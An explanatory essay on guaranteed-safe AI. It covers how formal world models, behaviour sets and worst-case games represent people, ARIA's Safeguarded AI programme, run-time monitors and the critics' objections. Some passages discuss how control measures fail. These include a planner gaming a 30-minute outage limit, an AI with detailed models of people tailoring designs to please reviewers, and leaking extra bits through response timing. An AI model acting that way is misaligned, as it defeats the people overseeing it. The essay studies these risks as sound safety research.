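# Representing people inside formal world models for safety verification

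## How an AI's plan is checked, and where people enter the model

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling capable AI systems. Under all of them, nobody acts on an AI's plan until a separate program has used a mathematical model of the world to show that the plan stays within stated safety limits. Engineers already write such models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. The proposals would extend the practice to AI systems that run power supply, medical care or transport more widely. Models for those systems have to include people, whose actions nobody can predict closely and whose safety is the reason for the limits.

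### One night on an electricity network

An imaginary AI plans the overnight switching on a regional electricity network. Physical law determines how power divides among the connected lines, so an engineer who opens or closes a circuit breaker changes the power's route and can often relieve an overloaded line without building a new one. According to *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), the idea goes back to 1980, and real control rooms now have a decision-support tool, GridOptions, for planning such switching a day ahead. The imaginary AI goes further and writes the complete schedule from ten at night to six in the morning, with entries such as "open breaker 14 at 23:40, close it at 05:30".

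The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change the world. Here it contains the equations of power flow, the position of every breaker, the temperature of the lines and the demand at each substation. Engineers can use it to work out how much current the northern line will carry at midnight if breaker 14 opens at 23:40. The safety specification formally defines which effects are acceptable. For example, it might require that no line exceeds its rated current for more than ten minutes, and that the chance of the hospital losing its supply stays below one in a million per night. The verifier is a program that checks the AI's schedule against both and issues a proof or a bound, and a schedule that fails the check does not run.

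Without a world model, the verifier can check only rules about the schedule itself, for example that it never opens breakers 14 and 15 in the same minute. Whether a hospital ward loses power depends on what happens outside the computer, so checking that requires some description of the outside world.

People come into that description in three ways. Most obviously, they act. Suppose 20,000 households on the network own a car charger, and each decides when to plug in. The current on the northern line depends on those decisions, and the AI controls none of them.

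The schedule can also harm people, for example by cutting power to someone who depends on an electric ventilator at home, or by making a line live again at 05:30 while a repair crew is working on it. The model needs variables that describe these people's condition, such as hours without power or whether anyone is touching the line, because a specification can only forbid what the model can represent.

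Some people operate the system. An engineer approves the schedule, watches for alarms and takes over if something goes wrong. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as a tool that leaves the human in full control, and AI support in control rooms as still in its infancy, so for now the engineer judges whether a plan is safe to use on the network. The proof for a verified system might instead assume that the engineer answers an alarm within five minutes, and it would no longer apply if another alarm kept her from doing so.

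One person can fill all of these roles in a single night. The repair crew's foreman moves around the site, can get an electric shock, and has to confirm by radio that his people are clear of the line.

### What the definition asks for

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), defines a guaranteed-safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier derives from a world model and a safety specification. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation or, where neither is available, an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing time grows. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its surroundings that are relevant to the specification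 and, where feasible, over-approximate them.

An over-approximation is a model that includes everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. For example, if each of the 20,000 car chargers draws at most 7 kilowatts, a model that allows any total load from 0 to 140 megawatts covers every load the households can create. It is also a coarse model of people, meaning one that keeps only a few features of human behaviour. It includes the number and size of the chargers but not people's reasons for charging their cars.

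The drawback is that the verifier rejects useful plans because the model allows a wider range of behaviour than people actually show. If the load on past nights never rose above 50 megawatts, a schedule that can handle 100 would very probably have worked, but the verifier still rejects it.

The definition requires the model to cover only the effects that *bear on the specification*, so if the specification never mentions the repair crew, no one has to model the crew. An omitted harm is a harm to people that the world model cannot express or the specification does not mention, and it can occur even when the proof has no errors.

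The paper's appendix puts the definition into symbols. Write S for the possible states of the world, A for the AI's actions and O for what the AI observes. A world model is then a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

where Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them. For each state and each action, m returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. If the set has a single member, this is an ordinary probabilistic model. If it has more, it is a credal set, which modellers use when they know the right probability only within limits. A survey might show, for instance, that the chance of a given car charging at one in the morning lies somewhere between 10 and 40 percent. The credal set contains every distribution that respects those limits, and the guarantee has to hold for the least favourable of them.

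A policy is a rule that selects the AI's next action based on what the AI has seen and done so far. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result is within a permitted range.

The formula has no separate symbol for people. A contains only the AI's actions, so whatever residents, patients and engineers do must be part of m, which describes how one state leads to the next. S must include their injuries, or the specification cannot refer to them.

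### How good can a model of people be?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the switching schedule.

| Level | Kind of world model | On the electricity network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | An AI that has learned from past schedules, with nothing to check it against |
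| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts line currents |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which developers test against models that people have made | A system that proposes many accounts of night-time demand, tested against the engineers' own |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full | A demand model that engineers have read line by line |
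| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A line-heating model with a proof that links it to basic physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The rule that breakers 14 and 15 never open in the same minute |

Dalrymple and colleagues expect a single system to mix levels, with stronger models for its machinery and weaker ones for its dealings with the social world. They write that a designer may want level 5 for sensors but cannot have that rigour for social phenomena. The upper levels are hard to reach even when modelling the human body. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone, so those facts have to come from observation.

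Human behaviour is even harder to model. Hand-written models may never be accurate enough where an AI deals directly with human users or a whole economy, and models learned from data tend to make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

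A world model can represent people through nondeterminism, which in computer science means leaving a choice open so that a guarantee must hold for every way it could go. Unlike randomness, nondeterminism doesn't involve assigning probabilities to the options. For each person, the model defines a behaviour set, the actions or habits it allows that person to show, and the verifier must confirm that the specification holds for every member of the set. An auditor can read and dispute a statement such as "between 0 and 20,000 chargers in use."

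This does preserve interpretability, but it is unclear whether useful plans would remain, because the paper offers sketches of applications rather than measurements. For self-driving cars, the world model includes models of humans and their preferences and objectives. For a medical diagnosis system, it consists of the human body and environmental factors, so it represents the patient as someone who can fall ill but not as someone who might skip the tablets. For household robots, the specification requires that no human come to harm, but the world model as listed covers only the layouts of homes, the tasks and the constraints on the robot, and includes no people. These sketches are a few lines each and are not finished designs, but they suggest how easily a model can omit one of the roles people play.

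People also adapt to AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so a million safe test miles could stop being good evidence that the cars are safe. They make this point against relying on tests, but it applies equally to a behaviour set based on observations made before the AI was deployed.

A partial answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model is to include the model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, then a plan with a perfect proof still satisfies the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens over long runs. The night has 16 half-hour steps, so an error rate of one in a thousand per step leaves a guarantee of 98.4 percent. Over a year of nights, or 5,840 steps, the same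 error rate leaves only 0.3 percent, although the network may be far safer than the proof can show.

The authors also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing for models of people than for models of machines, because such an AI might predict people well using an internal model that nobody can read, and the scheme needs one that auditors can read. It is harder to dismiss their remaining reply that any method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that these are at least written down in a world model.

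### When an assumption fails at two in the morning

Once the model's assumptions are written down, a run-time monitor can check during operation whether they still hold, for example by comparing the measured load with the range assumed in the proof. If the load leaves that range, the main plan can no longer be shown to be safe, and a simpler fallback plan that the verifier approved in advance takes over. Switching the AI off is often not a suitable fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI controlling a moving car. In their example, the backup system makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings, so it stays valid in more situations, and it has a smaller core set of rules to satisfy.

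The arrangement reduces the problem of over-caution. The main schedule can assume a load below 100 megawatts, with a fallback that can handle the full 140. The designers can also shorten the horizon by verifying two hours of switching at a time and starting again with new readings. But the fallback needs enough time to act, and the monitor needs something it can measure. A meter can read the load on a line, but a tired engineer's attention and the repair crew's location are much harder to measure, and the fallback may depend on both.

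### ARIA's programme, from power grids to software

The idea predates the 2024 paper. In 2022 David Dalrymple, writing online as davidad, proposed in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* to separate jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do together: learning a world model and people's wishes, making plans based on them, and acting in real time. He wanted an AI that could help end the period of acute risk to humanity. The plan depended on the hypothesis that a group of people could fully understand the AI's world model, in the way that people understand existing science.

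The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, then took up a more modest version with Dalrymple as programme director. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, describes a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. One strand of the programme would build tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would adapt frontier AI to the workflow, and another would try the result in practice. Teams of people would audit the models, because every proof depends on those models.

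People appear in this thesis where one model connects to another, as when a lockdown in an epidemic model changes demand in a power grid model. The list of possible applications included power dispatch, medical devices and robots in human environments. But power lines meet the criteria for an early demonstration better than the people who use them do, because those criteria were a solid scientific consensus, good measurements and outcomes that do not depend on small differences in starting conditions.

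In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand, for which it had earmarked £18 million. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said that every frontier model of the previous year had surpassed his expectations, and that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen none of the competing teams.

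The agency then dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems, let the first-phase projects finish, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA gives its reasons on the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*. The applications strand was meant to demonstrate a less risky way of deploying AI than the general-purpose chat interface, and events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk models openly. The need for guaranteed tools was also most urgent in cybersecurity. Dalrymple had added in the interview that feedback comes faster in information technology, which matters if society has less time to prepare.

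In version 2.0 of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis (May 2026), Nora Ammann, the new director, gave as a further reason that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. Her appendix of example applications still includes energy dispatch, transport routing, healthcare triage and robotics in human environments, but the current funding is for other work. ARIA has put £22 million of the programme's £59 million into eight cybersecurity projects, and the open call on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page is for security-critical software. Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, when the programme is due to end.

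None of these accounts gives the difficulty of modelling people as a reason for the change of course, so the change is not evidence that people cannot be modelled. It does postpone testing whether models can represent the resident, the patient and the engineer on the night shift. Cybersecurity models also include a person, the attacker, but engineers represent him with a fairly well-understood behaviour set, which specifies what he can and cannot do without predicting what he will try.

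Writing the proofs is becoming much less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This leaves the accuracy of the world model as a main limit. Ammann argues that as proof search grows, trust will depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, and people will have to audit those carefully. In the electricity network example, one such assumption is the 100-megawatt guess about what car owners will do.

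## Theory: a set of possible actions in place of a prediction

An engineer can assume that car chargers will draw at most 100 megawatts without predicting how much they will draw. The proof must then hold for every load up to that limit. The usefulness of this approach depends on how much human behavior she can correctly rule out.

### What the guarantee promises

Write H for the behaviour set and h for a single behaviour in it. A behaviour is a complete rule for how someone acts in each situation she might meet, and it may include chance ("forgets one morning in twenty"). If π is the AI's plan, the guarantee is

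P(harm under π, given h) ≤ ε for every h in H

where ε is the highest risk that the safety specification accepts. Dalrymple and colleagues extend the requirement to groups. The verifier has to validate the specification for each behaviour profile, meaning each way of assigning a permitted behaviour to every person in the model.

A plan passes only if it is safe for every behaviour in H, including the worst one, so a guarantee for H also holds for any subset of H. For example, a schedule that is safe for all loads up to 140 megawatts is also safe for all loads up to 100 megawatts. A designer who is unsure which behaviours to include can therefore make H larger than necessary without reducing safety.

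Each behaviour she adds to H can rule out plans but never make new ones usable, because a plan that passes with a wide H also passes with any narrower H inside it, while the reverse often fails. If she adds enough behaviours, she may have no usable plans left. Even doing nothing might fail the check, since patients without a reminder system also make mistakes with their tablets.

Once a person takes an action outside H, the guarantee gives no information. A load of 101 megawatts may well be only slightly riskier than 100, but the proof doesn't establish that. The line might carry the extra load all night or trip within minutes.

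### A week of tablets

Suppose a reminder system on a phone serves a patient who should take one tablet every morning and one every evening for seven days. The harm to avoid is a missed morning tablet followed by a double dose that evening. Let p be the chance that the patient misses the morning tablet, and q the chance that, having missed it, she takes two in the evening. On any one day the chance of harm is p × q, so over the week

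risk = 1 − (1 − pq)⁷

The simplest model gives each chance a single value. With invented values of 5 percent for both, the daily risk is 0.25 percent and the weekly risk is about 1.7 percent.

Nobody knows such numbers to two decimal places, though, so a credal set uses ranges instead, say 0.02 to 0.10 for p and 0.02 to 0.20 for q. The risk rises with both numbers, so the verifier can calculate the worst case from the upper ends alone, which give a weekly risk of about 13 percent. The lower ends give 0.3 percent. The patient's real risk could be anywhere in between, but the verifier uses the 13 percent figure.

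Full nondeterminism leaves both choices open, so H includes a patient who is certain to miss her tablet on Monday morning and take two that evening, which makes the upper bound 100 percent.

These three models differ only in the width of the range of probabilities they allow. A point probability is a range of zero width, and full nondeterminism is a range from 0 to 1. Designers can also combine the models, leaving one choice open and limiting the other. The table compares five models under a specification that allows a weekly risk of 5 percent.

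| Model of the patient | Upper bound on the weekly risk | Within 5 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05 and q = 0.05 | 1.7% | Yes |
| p up to 0.10, q up to 0.20 | 13% | No |
| At most two missed mornings, on any days; q up to 0.20 | 36% | No |
| Any number of missed mornings; q up to 0.20 | 79% | No |
| Both choices open | 100% | No |

The plan is the same in every row, but the reminder system would seem safe to a reader who saw only the first row and useless to one who saw only the last.

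The ranges allow for error in the survey, and they also mean that the 13 percent bound doesn't require the days to be independent of each other. The bound holds as long as the chance of a miss each morning is at most 0.10 and the chance of doubling is at most 0.20, whatever happened earlier in the week. Ranges also protect patients whose high risk an average would hide. Suppose nine patients in ten never miss a morning and the tenth misses half of them. The average miss rate is still 0.05 and the average risk is still below 2 percent, but with q at 0.05 the tenth patient has a weekly risk of 16 percent. If H includes her behaviour, the verifier has to count it, whereas a guarantee based on the average patient would leave her out.

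The designers could bring the plan below 5 percent with better evidence or different equipment. If q can be as high as 0.20, they have to show that the patient misses no more than about 3.6 percent of mornings, which a trial might or might not confirm. Alternatively, they could use a dispenser that releases one tablet at a time and withholds any that the patient missed. This makes the double dose impossible, and the bound falls from 100 percent to zero with both choices still open. It works only if H excludes a patient who pockets the morning tablet and swallows it with the evening one. But assuming that a patient does not hoard tablets is a much smaller claim than assigning a probability of forgetting, and someone can check it. In worst-case models, designs that remove a dangerous option generally do better than designs that rely on people not to take it.

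### When many people act at once

In a model of a crowd, the most important assumption is whether people act independently. Suppose each of the 20,000 car chargers from the earlier example is in use at one in the morning with probability 0.25, independently of the others. About 5,000 cars will be charging, and the number will almost never be more than about 300 above or below that, so the load is 35 megawatts, give or take two. The total is easy to predict, even though each owner is unpredictable, because of the law of large numbers.

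If we replace 0.25 with a range from 0.10 to 0.40 and the owners still act independently, the worst case is about 8,000 cars and a load of about 58 megawatts, well within the engineer's limit of 100. If they don't act independently, the limits on each owner hardly constrain the total. All 20,000 cars could charge together on 40 percent of nights, drawing 140 megawatts, and each car would still have a 40 percent chance of charging. A cheap tariff that starts at one o'clock could cause this, as could a default setting in a popular charging app.

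Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, where the law of large numbers doesn't help. She names electrical grids and supply chains among the good fits. But a grid is a good fit only if nothing prompts its customers to act at the same moment, and an AI that sends them price signals might do that.

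Crowds also create too many cases for the verifier to check one by one. Twenty thousand people with two options each have 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ behaviour profiles. But for the overloaded line, only the total load matters and more is always worse, so the verifier can check just the case where all 20,000 chargers are in use. This works because the model is coarse. If it also recorded where each owner lived and what she paid for electricity, no single case would obviously be the worst.

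### Planning against the worst plausible response

In these examples the designers fix H before the AI acts. But people also respond to the AI at each step, and an action that looks harmless now can lead to a situation where harm is unavoidable. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) handle this with the zero-sum game, a tool from control engineering. Engineers who study aircraft collision avoidance set limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack, then let an imaginary opponent choose the most dangerous manoeuvres within those limits. Bajcsy and Fisac replace the aircraft's manoeuvres with a person's responses.

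At each step the AI acts, which may mean showing a sentence on a screen, and the person responds. The state of the world, the AI's internal state z, and the person's beliefs and intentions then change. The AI has no direct access to those beliefs or to the rule by which the person decides. For each z, it has only a set of actions the person might take next, which Bajcsy and Fisac call a predictive action bound. This is a behaviour set that varies with the situation. The most cautious bound contains everything a person can do. Designers can narrow it, for example by excluding harmful actions that a user would take while fully aware of the consequences.

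A virtual adversary then chooses the person's actions from this set. Let ℓ(z) be a safety margin that is negative once the situation violates one of the person's critical needs. The value of a situation is

V(z) = max over AI policies, min over allowed human policies, of the smallest margin ever reached

If V(z) is zero or more, the AI can keep the person safe for every allowed response. If it is negative, some allowed course of behaviour ends in failure whatever the AI does.

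Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The harmless-sounding instruction "Take a bowl" may lead the child to put a metal bowl in the microwave two steps later, when the chatbot may have no chance to intervene. An AI that plans against the child's worst allowed response tells the child at the start to take a microwave-safe bowl.

A policy of this kind would be safe but nearly useless if it controlled everything, so Bajcsy and Fisac use it only as a fallback. The ordinary AI proposes each action. A monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the person safe after that action, and if it couldn't, the system substitutes a safer one. They prove that if the starting situation passes the monitor's check, the system never enters the failure set, for any ordinary AI policy and any human behaviour inside the bound. The proof doesn't depend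 on how the ordinary AI works, which is very useful when the AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

The theorem still assumes a good deal about everything else. Its failure set consists of the internal states in which the AI classifies the situation as a possible failure. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that a chatbot may not detect the psychological effect of a hurtful remark, so the theorem can hold even though the person is hurt. The monitor must also predict correctly whether the fallback will succeed. For dialogue, the monitor would have to be learned, and Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned components to allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leaves room for rare disasters. Before their paper, engineers had built safety filters only for physical systems, whose states are quantities like position and speed. The paper offers a theorem and a design for extending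 these filters to conversation, but does not test them on users.

### When the AI's messages change the person

In the game's equations, the person's next internal state depends on the AI's last action. This dependence is realistic, and it undermines the most obvious way to find H, which is to observe people and record what they do.

In the tablet example, suppose a good survey of patients put q, the chance of doubling up after a miss, at no more than 0.20. The reminder system then starts sending a message at six in the evening: "You missed your tablet this morning." Some patients will take this as a hint to catch up. If the message raises q to 0.5, the bound on the weekly risk rises from 13 percent to 30 percent. The survey was right about the patients it covered, but none of them had received the message.

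In principle, the remedy is to let H contain rules for responding instead of fixed habits, so that each possible message has its own range for q. If the system can send only five fixed texts, a trial can measure the response to each. With one text a day for a week, there are 78,125 possible sequences, too many to test separately but few enough for designers to reason about. If an AI wrote its own messages, the range would have to hold for any text it might compose, including the most persuasive one, but experimenters can measure persuasion only for the texts they try.

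Averages don't help here either, because an AI doesn't choose its messages at random. If developers train it to raise the share of tablets that patients take, it will tend towards wording that does so, and a message that frightens patients into taking double doses might score very well. A limit on what the AI may say can therefore help the proof more than a better model of the listener.

### Watching the assumption

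Run-time monitors check whether people's actions are still inside H. In a comment on Ammann's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, writes that he strongly favours such monitoring, but that anyone who took the guarantee literally would see no need for it. The word "guarantee" does suggest something unconditional, but the verifier's guarantee applies only while people's actions stay inside H, and the monitor checks that condition.

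How well a monitor works depends on the kind of H. A hard limit is easy to monitor. If the model excludes loads above 100 megawatts, a single reading of 101 proves that the assumption has failed. A limit on a probability is much harder to monitor, because no single event contradicts it. Suppose the model allows the patient a chance of up to 0.10 of missing each morning tablet, and the monitor raises an alarm at the third miss in a week. For a patient exactly at the limit, the monitor raises a false alarm in about 2.6 percent of weeks, which seems tolerable. But for a patient whose real miss rate is 0.30, three times the limit, the alarm goes off in only 35 percent of weeks. A stricter rule would catch more such patients but produce more false alarms. The harmful evening may also come after the first miss, before a third can trigger the alarm.

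Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes making monitoring part of verification, which he describes as a continuous process of calibrating a learned world model against the real environment. In his example, a warehouse delivery robot must avoid workers and other robots. After training in the main corridor, it finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, because the model contains no data on the forklifts there. A verifier that tracked where the data came from would mark the shortcut as uncertified. Delgrange builds on safe policy improvement, a technique that keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a policy change only if it is an improvement under all of them. This is a principled way to arrive at a behaviour set. The set is wide when there are few observations, because many models fit them, and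 it shrinks as data accumulate. Delgrange acknowledges that existing methods need a great deal of data and don't scale to general settings. His paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which leaves the fallback plan time to act. The verifier shows only that the system will stay, for the next couple of steps, in states from which a simpler, more conservative controller can recover. It doesn't have to show that the advanced controller is always safe. When a prediction shows that the system is about to leave those states, the simple controller takes over. The designers then need to bound people's behaviour only for a short time ahead, which is far easier than bounding it for a week. They also need a good way to recover, which is harder to provide when people are involved because some of their actions can't be undone. For example,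 a simple controller can stop a car, but it can't retrieve a tablet that a patient has already swallowed.

Some departures from H will escape any monitor, and designers can add an allowance for them. Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ does this. Their ε is not the accepted risk of harm but the chance of a modelling error in each of the n steps, so call it η to keep the two apart. If the patient stays inside H on any given day with probability at least 1 − η, given that she has done so until then, she stays inside it all week with probability at least (1 − η)⁷. Harm can occur while she is inside H, with a probability of at most ε, or after she has left it, so

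total risk ≤ ε + 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ

With ε at 13 percent and η at one in a hundred, the total comes to about 20 percent. The formula is mainly useful for deciding how wide to make H. Adding unusual behaviours to H lowers η and raises ε, so the best H is the one that minimises the sum. The formula also shows how much the total depends on η. No proof can supply this value, so someone has to estimate it by observing how often people do things that the model excludes.

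### Can anyone put bounds on people?

The critics accept the algebra but doubt that anyone can specify a set of actions H that includes everything people might actually do and is still small enough to leave useful plans.

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and at best over short periods. Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If it does, everything that follows from that bound is also true. This is a good answer to the charge of simplification, since an over-approximation errs on the safe side, but it doesn't explain how to find the right bound.

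Hatfield-Dodds addresses this point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports formal verification as one of several safety methods, but argues that a world model only shifts the problem, because its makers still have to convince others that it matches reality. He would prefer them to spend the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't. In his comment on Ammann's post, he calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be anything but vacuous. A vacuous bound is true but useless, like the 100 percent in the tablet example.

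Another objection, from a commenter in the forum discussion of Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues' paper, is that being conservative helps very little, because most of the difficulty is in predicting the world at all. Suppose the AI writes software and the harm to avoid is a hidden security flaw. If the world model can't distinguish flawed code from sound code, a cautious verifier has to reject all the code. To distinguish them, the model would probably need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it is supposed to check.

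Joar Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, argues that the model only has to predict the variables in the specification. Cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without a predictive model of its users. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. He suggests that one could similarly verify that an AI never copies itself to an outside computer or never tampers with a certain sensor. He also describes a chess program that nobody can beat within n moves. Verifying this requires an accurate model of the rules, and the rules are much easier to learn than how to play well.

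The chess case is stronger than it may look, because it does involve a person. The opponent can play any legal move, and the proof covers all of them without assuming anything about psychology. It works because the rules of chess limit the opponent to a short list of moves. Outside games, something else has to limit what people can do. A charger's rated power limits how much power car owners can draw, and a locked dispenser limits what patients can take. Road traffic researchers use physical limits on how fast people can move. Where such a limit exists, Hatfield-Dodds's charge of vacuity looks too strong, since the limit is real and useful plans can still be verified under it.

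Most of Skalse's other examples are properties of machines, so they need no model of people. An unbreakable protocol doesn't protect a customer who reads her password out to a caller. "The system never sends two reminders within an hour" is easy to verify, but it isn't what the patient's family cares about. The commenter makes much the same point, replying that engineers can already check bridges and protocols with existing tools. A new world model would need to let them check something they can't check now. Skalse suggests a detailed model of the human body, which could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. He thinks AI tools could make such a model possible before very long, but his answer leaves open how to handle a person's decisions.

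Another commenter asks Ammann how one would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Her post says the systems the approach is meant to contain include AIs that may be unsafe to talk to because they can model and exploit human psychology.

The only concrete reply in the thread comes from a third commenter and builds on an idea of Ammann's. If a proof shows that the AI's answer is the only correct one, the AI can choose only whether to give it or decline, and that choice conveys at most one bit of information. The commenter assumes that people are safe from any manipulation that uses fewer than N bits, and proposes letting them use the system no more than N times.

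This has the right form because H may contain any reaction and the restriction falls on the AI, as it did with the five fixed reminders. But the commenter notes that nobody knows a good value for N, that a thousand hostile bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than the same number spread over a year, and that the AI could leak extra information through the time it takes to answer. One could add that a limit on bits restricts how many messages an AI can choose between but does little to restrict what each message does, since a single bit is enough to tell a town whether to evacuate. Requiring a single correct answer also excludes most ordinary work, which is why the commenter who raised the question wanted to know what fraction of economically valuable tasks would remain.

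Ammann acknowledges that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when the question is feasibility, but to the dangers of AI in general when the question is importance. He adds that different advocates often make these two arguments, so this isn't a contradiction in any one person's position. But it does mean that the cases where people's actions are easiest to bound are not the ones that worry him most.

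The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Bounds on people's behaviour are believable where equipment or physical law enforces them, or where many people act independently. Nobody in the debate has produced a believable bound for a person who decides freely after reading whatever an AI chose to write, and on that case the sceptics have the stronger argument. Many cases of practical interest fall between these, such as a patient who answers a few fixed prompts or an engineer who has five minutes to respond to an alarm. Argument alone won't settle them. Hatfield-Dodds asks for a demonstration project and says he would love to lose his bet.

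### Why a detailed model of people can be a hazard

Bajcsy and Fisac recommend using a more detailed model if coarse ones make the verifier reject too many plans. They hope that generative AI trained on large amounts of human text and video will predict people's responses well enough to make the action bound narrower and more sensitive to context.

Kumar and Garrabrant had already given reasons for caution about modelling people in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They discuss advanced AI in general, and their main worry is about audits. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and the design looks good to its reviewers. If the AI has no model of people, the reviewers' approval is fair evidence that the design is good. If it has a detailed model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that suits the reviewers and not the passengers. They compare this to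 a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes her high marks weaker evidence that she knows the subject.

They also worry about mistakes in the software. A system that can predict how people respond is close in design to one that manipulates them, so a small fault could do more damage than in a system without that information. They give the example of a reversed sign in the objective. The safety game searches for the AI action that does best against the most harmful human response, and with one sign reversed it would search for the action that does worst. Bajcsy and Fisac recognise that others could misuse their framework for manipulation, but say its predictions are harder to exploit because it treats all plausible responses alike instead of ranking them by likelihood. This is also an argument for using sets instead of detailed forecasts.

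Two further concerns are more speculative. A sufficiently faithful simulation of a person might be able to suffer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". A program that predicts goal-directed people might also develop goal-directed parts of its own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk is small.

All this favours a coarse H. "Between 0 and 20,000 chargers in use" contains almost nothing that an AI could use to deceive a car owner or flatter an auditor. However, Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should model people either very well or not at all, so they don't recommend coarse models as such. They admit that not modelling people at all is difficult. A transit system is for people, so even its specification contains information about them, and it is hard to turn a vague human wish into a precise task without some model of the person who has it. A behaviour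 set comes close to their "not at all" if it records only what people can physically do, but not if it records which wording makes a patient double her dose.

The coarse model also protects only the part of the system that contains it. Kumar and Garrabrant note that an AI trained on text and video made by people is much more likely to develop models of people than one trained in an artificial environment. The planning AI in a guaranteed-safe system might well be a language model trained on such data. It would then contain a great deal of information about patients, even if the verifier represented them with only the two numbers p and q.

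## Theory: defining harm to a person, and the harms a specification omits

A verifier can't check that P(harm under π, given h) ≤ ε until someone has defined harm in terms of the world model's variables. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The designers could instead forbid only advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about whether borderline cases count as harm.

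Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything humans might want in every context). Level 3 is a set of hand-written rules for a few easily expressed properties, such as "the robot never hits anything". A general definition of harm would belong at about level 6, where hand-written rules cover safety comprehensively.

### Physical limits in place of wellbeing

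The simplest approach is to replace harm with a quantity an instrument can measure. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, report Dalrymple's example that you don't need to understand music to know your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels.

The example is based on what davidad called the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis in his 2022 draft ("deontic" means about duties and prohibitions). The hypothesis is that people can find a set of understandable, measurable features such that keeping them all near zero makes humanity's survival very likely, and that existing science allows an AI to keep them there. This is a much weaker goal than looking after everyone. According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad is optimistic that such limits could ensure safety for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution, but they add that relying on a partial solution for decades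 could be risky.

An 80-decibel limit protects only hearing. It permits a pump that runs at 60 decibels outside a bedroom window all night, and an insult spoken at a normal volume.

A planner can also satisfy a limit while defeating its purpose. Suppose the specification for the electricity network says that no household may lose power for more than 30 minutes at a time, because home ventilators have batteries that last 40 minutes. To shed load, a planner could cut off the same street for 29 minutes, restore power for five, and repeat this six times. Each cut complies with the limit, but the batteries don't have time to recharge. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The limit has to be more accurate as the planner gets better.

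### Harm as a fall below what a person could expect

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to define harm itself. They start with a causal model, a set of variables with equations that fix each variable's value from the others, so that one can work out what would have happened if something had been different. They then add the outcome for the person, a utility u between 0 and 1 for each possible outcome, and a default utility d, which is roughly what the person could normally expect. An action x with outcome o harms the person if two conditions hold:

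- **H1.** The outcome is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
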